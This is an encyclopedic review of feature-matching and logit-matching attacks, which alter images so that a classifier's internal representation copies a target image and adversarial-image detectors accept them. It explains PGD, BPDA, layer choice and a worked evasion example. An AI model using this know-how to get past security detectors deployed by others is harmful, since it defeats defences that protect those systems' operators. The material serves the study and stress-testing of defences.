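# Feature-Matching and Logit-Matching Attacks on Detectors of Adversarial Images

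## Adversarial images, detectors and the attacker's two tasks

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that a computer program labels it wrongly, while a person still sees what it originally showed. Some defences make the program harder to mislead. Others leave the program unchanged and add a detector, which checks images for signs of tampering and rejects suspicious ones. Feature-matching and logit-matching attacks are ways to get past detectors. The attacker alters an image until the numbers inside the program resemble those produced by an untouched image of another class, so a detector that relies on those numbers gives much the same result for both images. Some papers call these attacks "feature-level", but *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) uses that term for a different subject, visible changes made through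 an image generator.

### From pixels to class probabilities

The program is an image classifier, in this field nearly always a neural network. It receives an image as a list of pixel values and passes them through a chain of layers, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as

$$F = \mathrm{softmax} \circ F_n \circ F_{n-1} \circ \cdots \circ F_1$$

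The chain runs from right to left. The first layer, $F_1$, multiplies the pixel values by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. Each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before it. A layer's outputs are called its activations. The last layer, $F_n$, outputs one score for each class, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

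Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and truck, and a photograph of a cat produces the logits 3, 1 and 0. Raising $e$ to each logit gives about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8, so the probabilities are 84.4% for cat, 11.4% for dog and 4.2% for truck. The label is the class with the highest probability, here cat. If a change to the photograph raises the dog logit from 1 to 4 without changing the others, the probabilities become roughly 27%, 72% and 1%, so the label becomes dog. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged, and two images can therefore have identical probabilities but different logits.

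### Small changes, wrong labels

Researchers set a perturbation bound, written ε, on how much the attacker may change any pixel value. Without it, an attacker who wants an image classified as a dog could replace it with a picture of a dog. Much of the work on detectors uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, where the usual bound is 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so this bound lets each value change by at most 8.

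The bound rests on the assumption that such a small change doesn't alter the picture's true class. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the bound does not match what real attackers can do. They defend it because it makes robustness measurable, and because a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Carlini and Wagner used even smaller changes on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They made a well-known classifier mislabel images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change nobody can see.

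In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label will do. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that researchers prefer to report the case that makes their result stronger, so papers that propose attacks use targeted ones and papers that propose defences test against untargeted ones.

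### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to find an adversarial image within the bound is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the field's reference attack. It repeats one update:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the image after $i$ steps and $y$ is the correct label. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct label. In the example above, cross-entropy rises from 0.17 to 1.33 as the probability of cat falls from 84.4% to 26.5%.

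The gradient, $\nabla L$, gives the rate at which the loss would change if each pixel value increased slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, so every value moves by the same step α, often 2/255 when the bound is 8/255. The projection, Proj, clips any value that has moved outside the bound. A pixel value that started at 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128; four upward steps of 2 bring it to 128, and a fifth has no effect. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong label and subtracts the step, so that the loss falls.

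Without the sign function, an attack's steps shrink with the gradient, which for cross-entropy can be 100,000 times smaller when the classifier is confident than when two classes are almost tied. Tramèr and colleagues found a published evaluation whose code had left out the sign function. Its attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with a loss whose gradient varies less.

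Mądry and colleagues started each attack from a random point inside the bound. Across 100,000 starting points for the same image, the final losses were very close together. The researchers concluded that other attacks that use only gradients were unlikely to do much better, though they could not rule out isolated exceptions. The attacker can still vary the loss, and a matching attack uses the distance between two images' internal values as its loss.

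### Detectors and their thresholds

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial images during training and teaches the classifier their correct labels. This works only in part. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. The most robust one listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) labels 75.28% of images correctly under attack at 8/255. It is also less accurate on unmodified images than the best ordinary classifier, scoring 93.6% against 99.5%.

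Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection avoids less of this difficulty than it seems to, even though a detector need not recover the right label. A detector that withstands all changes up to ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands all changes up to ε/2. For any input, the classifier searches the images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and outputs that image's label. If the input is a natural image altered by at most ε/2, the search can find the original. Any other image it finds lies within ε of the original, where the detector accepts only correctly labelled images.

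The proof is useful for checking claims about detectors, though it does not provide a usable classifier because the search would take far too long to run. Tramèr showed that the results reported for 12 of 14 published detectors would imply classifiers far more robust than the state of the art. This is a good reason to test those 12 with stronger attacks before accepting their results, though it does not refute any of them.

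Most detectors compute a score for each image and reject the image if the score passes a threshold. The score may come from a second network trained to recognise adversarial images, from statistics of the classifier's activations, or from how much the classifier's output changes when the defender adds noise to the input. For example, *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a second classifier, the verifier, and computes the score as one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the first classifier's label.

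The defender cannot know what adversarial images will arrive, so the threshold has to come from natural images, meaning images that nobody made to mislead the classifier. For each predicted class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of held-out natural images assigned to that class. About 5% of natural images then score above the threshold and are wrongly rejected. This share is the false positive rate, and it was 5.55% on the CIFAR-10 test images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses the same procedure for models that combine images and text, with an example rate of 2%.

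The detection rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector rejects, and it is only informative alongside the false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested two early detectors on CIFAR-10 and found that catching 70% of adversarial images meant rejecting 40% of natural ones. A stricter limit on false positives lowers the detection rate. When an attack targets both of Vashagh and Razavi-Far's networks, their method detects 38.8% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images at a 5% false positive rate and 21.5% at 1%. The choice of threshold depends on the use. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues this for medical scans, where a hospital may care most about false alarms or most about missed attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend that authors publish the full curve of detection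 rates against false positive rates.

### A wrong label and acceptance

Once a detector is in place, the attacker has to make the classifier give a wrong label and also keep the detector's score on the accepted side of the threshold, within the same perturbation limit ε.

An attacker who ignores the second task, evading the detector, usually gets caught. One detector in the 2017 study by Carlini and Wagner added a class for adversarial images to the classifier. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it detected 98.5% of the images they had made against the unprotected classifier. When they ran the same attack on the classifier with the added class, it succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only about 10% larger.

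The two tasks can also conflict. Tramèr and colleagues describe a 2019 detector by Hu and colleagues that makes two checks. It first adds random noise to the image and rejects the image if the class probabilities shift too much. It then runs its own gradient attack on the image and rejects the image if the label takes too many steps to change. If the attacker stops as soon as the label flips, the image is very close to the boundary between two classes, and the noise check will probably reject it. If the attacker continues until the wrong label withstands noise, the step count rises and the second check rejects the image.

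### What the attacker knows

Research on these defences normally assumes a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the classifier, its weights and the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes the same, except that when a defence uses random numbers, the attacker knows how the defence draws them but not which ones it will draw.

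This is more than most real attackers know. The assumption comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning. A defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system, and a detector's design does not meet both conditions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives a second reason for the assumption: white-box tests measure a system against the worst case. A defence that survives them should also survive an attacker who knows less.

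An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence being tested. Carlini and colleagues consider evaluations without one to be "of very limited utility". But a defence that withstands one adaptive attack may still fail against another. Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences, nearly all of which had withstood their creators' own adaptive attacks, and defeated all thirteen with better attacks.

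### Steps that give no useful gradient

The obvious way to handle both tasks is to add the detector's score to the loss and run PGD on the combined loss. This requires the gradient of the score, and many detectors do not provide a usable one.

The detector by Hu and colleagues has several of the usual obstacles to gradient-based attacks. Its step count is a whole number, so a tiny change to a pixel nearly always leaves the count unchanged and the gradient is zero. At the few places where the count does change, it jumps. Rounding has the same effect, and *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) mentions two defences from 2017 and 2018 that round the input in this way. Random noise gives the same image a different score each time, so a gradient from a single draw may point the wrong way. The detector also runs an attack internally, and differentiating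 through that loop is slow and requires multiplying many factors together across the passes, so the product can shrink to nothing or grow out of control.

Such obstacles are common. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on them. They broke six of those defences completely and one partially.

Attackers handle randomness with expectation over transformation (EOT), in which they compute the gradient for several random draws and follow the average. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced EOT for physical objects, which may be photographed from any angle. The paper's 3D-printed turtle was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

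Attackers can handle steps without a gradient by using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. The attacker runs the real step when computing the output, but substitutes a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If the step returns nearly the same image it received, as denoising does, the substitute can be a function that returns its input unchanged.

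Attackers often need to combine BPDA with averaging the gradient over random draws. ME-Net, a defence from 2019, drops pixels at random and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one ME-Net model on CIFAR-10 to 35% with BPDA alone, and to 15% when they also averaged the gradient over 40 draws.

However, BPDA's substitute has to resemble the real step, and Tramèr and colleagues warn against using BPDA on functions that are not almost differentiable. It is therefore poorly suited to a count of attack steps. A matching attack avoids this problem because it needs a gradient only from the classifier.

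## How one image is given another image's representation

Researchers first matched representations to learn about neural networks, not to defeat detectors. Earlier attacks aimed only to produce a wrong label. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, considered the success of those attacks perhaps unsurprising, because each label covers a large region of possible activations and an attacker only has to reach any point in that region. They set the harder task of imperceptibly altering a photograph so that its activations at a chosen layer came close to those of one particular photograph from another class. They called the result a feature adversary.

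The attacker alters a photograph, the source image, to copy the activations of a target image, which the paper calls the guide. An image's representation at a chosen layer is the list of numbers formed by its activations there. Most of the experiments used Caffenet, an ImageNet classifier that takes 154,587 pixel values as input. Its early layer Conv2 has 186,624 activations, and FC7, the last layer before the logits, has 4,096.

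### Distance as the loss

Write $I_s$ for the source image, $I_g$ for the target image and $\phi_k(I)$ for the representation of an image $I$ at layer $k$. The attacker looks for the image

$$I_\alpha = \arg\min_I \lVert \phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert I - I_s \rVert_\infty < \delta$$

The attack minimises the squared distance between two representations, which is the sum of the squared differences between matching activations. Suppose a layer had only three activations, and the source image produced 4, 0 and 1 while the target image produced 0, 3 and 1. The squared distance would be 16 + 9 + 0 = 25, so the distance would be 5. An altered image that produced 1, 2 and 1 would be at a distance of about 1.4 from the target, 28% of the original distance.

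The condition on the right is the perturbation bound, here written δ instead of ε. Sabour and colleagues usually set it to 10, slightly above the 8 typical for CIFAR-10. They acknowledged that the largest pixel change is not the best measure of what people can see, but preferred limiting it to limiting the overall distance between the images. One value of δ suited most images and networks, and only layers near the input needed a larger one. They found no perturbed natural photograph in which the target image was visible.

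Neither the class label nor any layer after $k$ appears in this loss. The attacker runs the target image through the network once and keeps its representation as a fixed list of numbers. The gradient for the altered image is then

$$2\,J^{\top}\big(\phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g)\big)$$

where $J$ is a table of the rates at which each activation changes with each pixel value. In the example with three activations, the differences at the start are 4, −3 and 0, so the first activation has to fall, the second has to rise and the third is already right. The gradient for a pixel adds up its effects on all the activations, weighted by these differences. If raising a pixel value lowers the first activation and raises the second, the attacker raises it. For FC7 the whole table would have more than 600 million entries, but ordinary machine learning software computes the product in one backward pass without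 building the table.

### The L-BFGS-B solver

Projected gradient descent can minimise this loss, but Sabour and colleagues used an older method, L-BFGS-B. Byrd, Lu and Nocedal designed it for problems with a large number of variables, each with a lower and an upper limit (*A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*). Here the variables are the pixel values, and the perturbation bound sets their limits.

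Besides the gradient, L-BFGS-B estimates curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient itself changes as the image changes. A full table of curvatures for Caffenet's input would have about 24 billion entries. The method instead stores a few recent steps, usually fewer than ten, and for each one records how the image changed and how the gradient changed with it. Each iteration then goes as follows:

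1. Build a quadratic approximation of the loss from its current value, its gradient and the estimated curvature.
2. Move the pixel values in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, stopping each one that reaches a limit, until the approximation stops falling. Values that are at a limit by then stay fixed for the rest of the iteration.
3. Minimise the approximation over the remaining pixel values, and cut the move short if it would take any of them past a limit.
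4. Try the move on the real loss and shorten it until the loss falls by enough.

Sabour and colleagues allowed at most 500 iterations when they compared networks. The attack does not depend on this solver. Carlini and Wagner preferred the Adam optimiser for their own attacks because it found adversarial images quickly, although they had to add a way to keep the variables within limits because Adam has none built in.

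### Labels and distances

The researchers drew 100 random pairs of source and target images from ImageNet and altered each source image to match its target's representation at FC7, with δ set to 10. Caffenet never gave an altered image the source's label, and it gave 95% of them the target's label. On five other networks, trained to recognise objects, scenes or both, 97% to 100% of altered images got the target's label. The logits depend on the image only through FC7, so a close enough match there produces similar logits and usually the same label. Networks not used in the attack misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, though usually not as the target's class.

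A label shows only that the copy was close enough to cross into another class. For a finer measure, Sabour and colleagues divided the distance between the altered image and the target by the distance between the source and the target, both at the matched layer. A ratio of 1 means no progress and 0 means a perfect copy. Below 0.5, the altered image must be closer to the target than to its own source. The average ratios for Caffenet were:

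| Matched layer | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 15 | δ = 20 | δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| FC7 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

At FC7, a bound of 10 removes 88% of the distance, and larger bounds remove little more. At Conv2, almost half the distance remains even with a bound of 25. The number of activations may partly explain the difference, since the attacker controls about 38 pixel values per activation at FC7 and fewer than one at Conv2. But it cannot be the only reason, because Norm2, an early layer with 43,264 activations, was harder to match than Conv3, a later layer with 64,896.

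A larger experiment at FC7 used more than 20,000 pairs. With δ at 5, the ratio stayed above 0.8 in only 0.1% of them. With δ at 10, only 8% of altered images were closer to their source than two images of the source's class are to each other on average. All the pairs used the same 20 source images, combined with targets from all 1,000 classes, so the experiment is strong evidence that the choice of target hardly matters but weaker evidence about the choice of source.

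Sabour and colleagues also used a published technique to reconstruct images from their activations. Reconstructions from lower layers looked more like the source, and those from higher layers looked like the target. When they matched Conv3, the reconstruction from Conv3 was a mixture of the two. Matching a high layer therefore does not match the layers below it, which matters for any detector that uses several layers.

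Vision transformers, a newer kind of network that splits an image into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others, have the same weakness. In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) minimised the same squared distance on these networks, using plain gradient steps followed by clipping. Their images were medical, mostly photographs of the retina. Between 73% and 86% of the altered images received the target's correct label. This understates how well the matching worked, because the classifiers also mislabel some natural images. One classifier was right on only 81.3% of unaltered images, so even perfect copies of its targets would have received the correct label only about that often. It gave the correct label to 74% to 76% of the altered images. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*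 (2024) reports the same effect on ImageNet, and also matches a target's representation starting from random noise.

Shams and colleagues noticed that adding random noise changed the labels of altered images far more readily than those of original images. An altered image can thus have nearly the same representation as its target even though images only slightly different from it do not.

### Comparing the copies with natural images

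A representation could be close to the target's and still have an oddity not found in any natural image's representation. Sabour and colleagues looked for such oddities in three ways.

The researchers first compared nearest neighbours, the natural images whose representations lie closest to that of a given image. For 100 pairs on each of six networks, they found the three nearest neighbours of the target and of the altered image. On Caffenet the two sets were identical in 71% of cases and shared at least two images in 95%. On the other networks they were identical in 72% to 91% of cases. To measure how isolated each image is, the researchers also ranked the images of each class by their average distance to their three nearest neighbours. On Caffenet the altered image and its target typically differed by 6 percentile points in this ranking, and by 65 in the worst case.

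The next check assumed that, near any one image, natural representations lie roughly along a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer has activations. For each target, the researchers took its 20 nearest neighbours, picked 15 at random and fitted a bell-shaped probability distribution to them. They used probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which the 15 points vary most and treats variation in all other directions as noise of equal size. They centred the distribution on the target and computed how likely the altered image was under it, relative to the target itself. For comparison, they did the same for the five neighbours they had left out and for the 41st to 50th nearest neighbours.

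The altered images fitted these local distributions well at both FC7 and the middle layer Pool5. The results were similar whether the targets came from the network's training images or from images it had not trained on. Sabour and colleagues took this as a sign that the effect is a property of the representation itself, not a failure to generalise beyond the training images.

If the surface curves sharply or the neighbours are far apart, such a distribution describes them badly. The third check therefore used only directions. For a point $z$, a target $g$ and $k$ reference points $x_i$ near the target, the angular consistency is

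$$\Omega(z,g) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\langle x_i - z,\; x_i - g\rangle}{\lVert x_i - z\rVert \, \lVert x_i - g\rVert}$$

Each term is the cosine of the angle between the direction from $z$ to a reference point and the direction from $g$ to the same reference point. The average is 1 if each pair of directions agrees. It is low if $z$ is far off the surface, because the reference points then lie in nearly the same direction from $z$ but in many different directions from the target. The altered images again resembled natural neighbours of the target.

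None of this proves that a detector would accept the images. Both local checks centre on the target, and the altered images lie much closer to their targets than natural images of a class lie to their nearest neighbours, so a good score partly reflects that small distance. Fifteen points can also reveal at most 14 directions of variation in a layer with 4,096 activations, so this check could easily miss a regular deviation. Sabour and colleagues compared distributions without setting a threshold, so the results include no detection rate or false positive rate.

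### Images optimised only for a wrong label

The same checks gave different results for an older kind of adversarial image. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced an attack that minimises the classifier's loss for a chosen wrong label, plus a penalty on the size of the change. The paper described the resulting images as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever find.

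Sabour and colleagues made images in this way and found their nearest natural neighbours at FC7. A feature adversary was about as isolated as its nearest neighbour. For images optimised only for a label, the isolation rankings of an image and its neighbour were only weakly related, and a local distribution around the neighbour described the image poorly.

They then compared which units of the network were active. Caffenet sets negative activations to zero, so any image leaves many units at exactly zero, and the rest are active. For each altered image, they divided the number of units active for both it and its source by the number active for at least one of them. At FC7 this share was 12% for feature adversaries and 39% for label-only images. If each image activated 1,000 units, a feature adversary would have about 214 active units in common with its source, and a label-only image about 561.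 The shares already differed in the first convolutional layer, at 78% and 94% respectively. Matching a representation thus switches off most of the source's active units at FC7 and switches on others, while producing a wrong label changes fewer units.

This required repeated steps. Sabour and colleagues also tried changing every pixel value by δ in a single step, using the sign of the gradient of the distance. The local distributions fit the resulting images less well than they fit the images from the full optimisation.

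### The linear explanation

When Sabour and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in November 2015, the leading explanation of adversarial images was less than a year old. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. For example, an activation might multiply 150,000 pixel values by weights with an average size of 0.001 and add up the results. If an attacker raises each pixel value by 1 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 1 where the weight is negative, the activation grows by 150, even though each change is invisible.

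If this also explained feature adversaries, an attacker should be able to make them with a linear approximation of the network. Sabour and colleagues replaced the representation by

$$\phi(I) \approx \phi(I_s) + J_s^{\top}(I - I_s)$$

where $J_s$ holds the rates of change at the source image, and minimised the distance to the target under the same bound. They then ran the resulting images through the real network. At FC7 the distance never fell below 80% of its original value, against 12% for the ordinary attack with δ at 10. Allowing larger changes did not reliably help, because the approximation gets worse further from the source.

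The researchers concluded that linearity may not explain feature adversaries. The experiment rules out only a single linear approximation that holds for all images within the bound. The network may still be nearly linear over each small step, which is enough for the ordinary attack because it recomputes the gradient as it goes. The counts of active units are further evidence against a single approximation, since a layer of this kind acts as a linear function only while the same units stay active, and matching replaces most of them.

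Others have questioned whether linearity explains even how adversarial images get wrong labels. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that adding pixels increases both the original activation and the change to it, so their ratio stays the same. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that networks are less linear in the direction of a one-step gradient attack than in random directions.

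### Networks with random weights

Training might have been the cause instead. A network that learns to recognise 1,000 classes also learns to ignore much of an image, and perhaps an attacker exploits what it ignores. To test this, Sabour and colleagues ran the attack on untrained versions of Caffenet. Some had weights drawn at random, as is usual before training. Others had random weights adjusted to be orthonormal, which stops a layer from stretching some directions much more than others.

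The attack worked on both untrained networks. With δ at 10, it reduced the distance at FC7 to 12% of its original value with orthonormal weights, the same as on the trained network, and to 26% with ordinary random weights. With δ at 25, it reached 4% with ordinary random weights and 5% on the trained network. Conv2 was harder to match without training. With δ at 10, the distance there fell to 78% with orthonormal weights and 81% with ordinary random weights, compared with 66% on the trained network.

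Training is therefore not necessary for the effect, and Sabour and colleagues suggested the network's structure may be a significant factor. They did not identify which part is responsible, and wrote that finding the cause would take more experiments.

Daniely (2025) later proved a related result in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*. With high probability, a small change to the input of a random convolutional network can flip the sign of its output. Earlier proofs had covered networks whose layers connect every input to every output. The change that Daniely's theorem requires shrinks as the number of values at each position of the input grows, and a colour photograph has only three values at each pixel, so the theorem has little bearing on a network like Caffenet. The theorem also concerns the sign of a single number, which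 is much easier to change than it is to bring 4,096 activations close to chosen values.

### Where the attack failed

The method did not always work on low-resolution images or handwritten characters. On LeNet, a small early network, the researchers had to raise the bound for some MNIST and CIFAR-10 images until traces of the target became visible, which defeats the purpose. They gave no success rates for these cases. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, about a fiftieth as many as a Caffenet input, so the attacker has far fewer to adjust. The strong results on ImageNet do not by themselves show that matching would succeed on CIFAR-10, which much of the research on detectors uses.

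The attack also often failed at FC7 in a version of Caffenet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, where the solver stopped before the altered image came close to the target. The same attack worked readily at the next layer, whose outputs are the logits. Sabour and colleagues suggested that the fine-tuning had distorted FC7, so that distance there no longer usefully measured similarity between images. They also listed network depth, the area of the image that each unit responds to, and the kind of images as possible causes of the failures, but tested none of them. An attacker's choice of layer therefore matters, and the logits may be easy to copy even when a hidden layer is not.

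The paper contains no attack on a detector. It asks whether a network could learn to recognise feature adversaries, but leaves this to future work because training would need a large and varied collection of them.

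## Why matching works without the detector's gradient

A short argument shows why a detector might accept a feature adversary. Suppose a detector uses only numbers that the classifier produces. Write $\phi(x)$ for the representation of an image $x$ at some layer, and $h$ for everything the detector does with it. The detector's result is then

$$D(x) = h(\phi(x))$$

If an altered source image has the same representation as a target image, the detector $h$ receives the same input for both and returns the same output. Both images also get the same label, because the label is computed from that representation. An attacker who copies the representation of an accepted dog photograph therefore gets both the label "dog" and the detector's acceptance.

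The argument holds for any function $h$, including one that counts, rounds, searches a collection of training images or runs a second neural network. If $h$ uses random numbers, two runs can give different results, but both images have the same chance of acceptance. The attacker needs only the gradient of $\phi$, so BPDA is unnecessary. This is why Tramèr and colleagues recommend feature adversaries for evading a classifier and a detector jointly.

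Yao, Bielik and colleagues explain the same idea in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). Many defences look for a property that separates adversarial images from natural ones, and the attacker can target that property directly instead of the defence's more complicated formula. Hu and colleagues, who built a detector themselves, had warned in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) that an attacker who knows which features a detector uses can imitate them by gradient descent. With enough steps, an adversarial image can look even more harmless than a natural one.

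### How close the copy has to be

An attack rarely reproduces a representation exactly, so the argument needs a form that allows for error. Let $r$ be the distance from the target's representation to the nearest representation that the detector rejects. By definition, the detector accepts everything closer to the target than that:

$$\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x_t) \rVert < r \;\Rightarrow\; D(x') = \text{accept}$$

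Here $x'$ is the altered source image and $x_t$ is the target image. It does not matter how jagged $h$ is beyond distance $r$. Within that distance, the detector's output is constant, so its gradient is zero. A zero gradient would stop an attack that follows the detector's gradient, but the attacker can still follow the gradient of the distance to the target.

The label has a similar limit, the distance from the target to the nearest representation with a different label. A copy within both limits of the target is certain to succeed, and one further away may still succeed because the accepted region can extend well beyond $r$ in some directions.

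*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes an attack with this kind of stopping rule. The attack takes gradient steps until the distance to the target falls below a preset threshold or the network gives the desired label. An attacker who knew $r$ could use it as the threshold, but $r$ is hard to calculate for a complicated detector. It is easier to run the detector every few steps and stop when it accepts the image.

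The measure of distance should suit the detector. *Adversarial Robustness* (2017) used the Euclidean distance between logits against OpenMax, a replacement for softmax, because OpenMax also uses Euclidean distances. Other detectors use cosine distance, which compares the directions of two representations regardless of length.

### A worked example

A detector might compute the gap between the two highest logits and accept an image only if the gap is between 2 and 9. The lower threshold rejects images unusually close to the boundary between two classes, and the upper one rejects images classified with unusually high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues observed that most existing attacks produce one of these two kinds of image. The detector's yes-or-no output has no useful gradient.

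The source is a photograph of a cat, and the attacker wants the label "dog". The target is a natural photograph of a dog.

| Image | Cat logit | Dog logit | Truck logit | Gap | Label | Detector's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | cat | accepted |
| Target | 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 | dog | accepted |
| Source after ordinary PGD | −8 | 25 | −3 | 28 | dog | rejected |
| Source after matching | 1.2 | 5.7 | 0.1 | 4.5 | dog | accepted |

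Ordinary PGD overshoots because its loss keeps falling as the logit gap grows past 9, even though the cross-entropy for "dog" is already only 0.009 at the target's logits. In matching, a dog logit above 6 increases the distance to the target, so the next steps bring it back down.

The shortest way out of the accepted region is to raise the cat logit by 1.5 and lower the dog logit by 1.5, which reduces the gap to 2. This move has a length of about 2.1, while reaching a gap of 9 takes a move of about 2.9, so $r$ is about 2.1. The matched image is 0.37 from the target, well within $r$. The source started 7.1 away, so the attack had to remove 70% of the distance and removed 95%.

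Against such a simple detector, an attacker could also run ordinary PGD and stop once the gap passes 2. Weak attacks sometimes succeed in a similar way. Yao and colleagues' attack-search tool found a weak form of PGD that the detector by Hu and colleagues withstood on only about 3% of images. Yao and colleagues explain that the attack evaded the detector because it did not produce overconfident predictions. With matching, however, the attacker doesn't need to know the thresholds, or even which logits the test compares.

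The defender could try to make $r$ smaller. If the detector accepted only gaps between 4.9 and 5.1, $r$ would shrink to 0.07 and the matched image would fail, but so would almost every natural photograph. A defender who wants few false positives has to accept the normal variation among natural images, and a good copy can differ from its target by much less than that. A detector can still catch close copies if they all deviate in a regular way that natural images do not.

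### Which layer to copy

Each layer receives only what earlier layers have computed, so matching a whole early layer exactly guarantees a match in every later activation, the logits, the probabilities and the label. Matching the logits exactly guarantees a match only in the probabilities and the label, and the hidden layers can still differ. Matching the probabilities does not guarantee that the logits match.

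An early layer gives wider coverage but is harder to match within the bound, as the Caffenet results showed. Logits are usually the easiest to match, and a CIFAR-10 classifier has only ten of them. A sensible choice is the latest layer from which the attacker could still compute every number the detector uses. If the detector uses only logits, that layer is the logits. If it uses several layers, the attacker can match the earliest one or minimize the sum of the distances at all of them.

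Matching is useful only if the detector ignores enough of the image that a small change to the source can reproduce the rest of the target. The factorisation alone doesn't guarantee this, because it holds for every detector if $\phi(x) = x$. Matching $\phi$ would then require turning the source image into the target image, which would exceed the perturbation bound.

Copying an early layer's representation only approximately has a further weakness, because later layers can magnify the remaining difference. This matters for the defence in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018). At every layer, the defence finds the 75 training images whose representations are nearest to the input's. It computes a credibility score by comparing how well their labels agree with the predicted label against the agreement for held-out natural images. The search for neighbours has no useful gradient,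 so the paper tests the defence with an attack that copies the first layer's representation.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, noted that this attack relies on a close match at the first layer carrying over to all the others. They called that "excessively strict", because the attacker needs only enough neighbours from the wrong class. Their own attack optimises the altered image to come within a threshold distance of several wrong-class training images at each layer. They tested both attacks on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a bound of 0.2. The defence's accuracy was 88.9% under the first-layer attack and 17.4% under the new one.

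The new attack also used more targets and a different loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of layer. The attack's images had an average credibility of 0.10, against 0.66 for natural images, so an image could be misclassified and still have unusually low credibility. However, Sitawarin and Wagner found that using credibility to reject such images would considerably reduce accuracy on natural ones.

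### Which image to copy

The simplest target is one natural image, picked at random from the class the attacker wants. Yao and colleagues define logit matching this way. Because a real photograph produced the target logits, the detector probably accepts them. An attacker who can run the detector can replace a rejected target before starting the attack.

Some targets are easier to reach than others. In the first-layer attack on Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, the target was the image of another class whose representation was already closest to the source's. This shortens the distance the attack has to cover, although a target so close to another class may have a smaller $r$. An attacker unsure which target is best can try several and keep any altered image that passes. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 99% of the time. Real attempts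 share the same source image, so the gain is probably smaller.

Using a group of targets can help against a detector that counts neighbours. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) uses a group of training images from one wrong class, chosen for their small average distance to the input, and updates the group as the attack proceeds.

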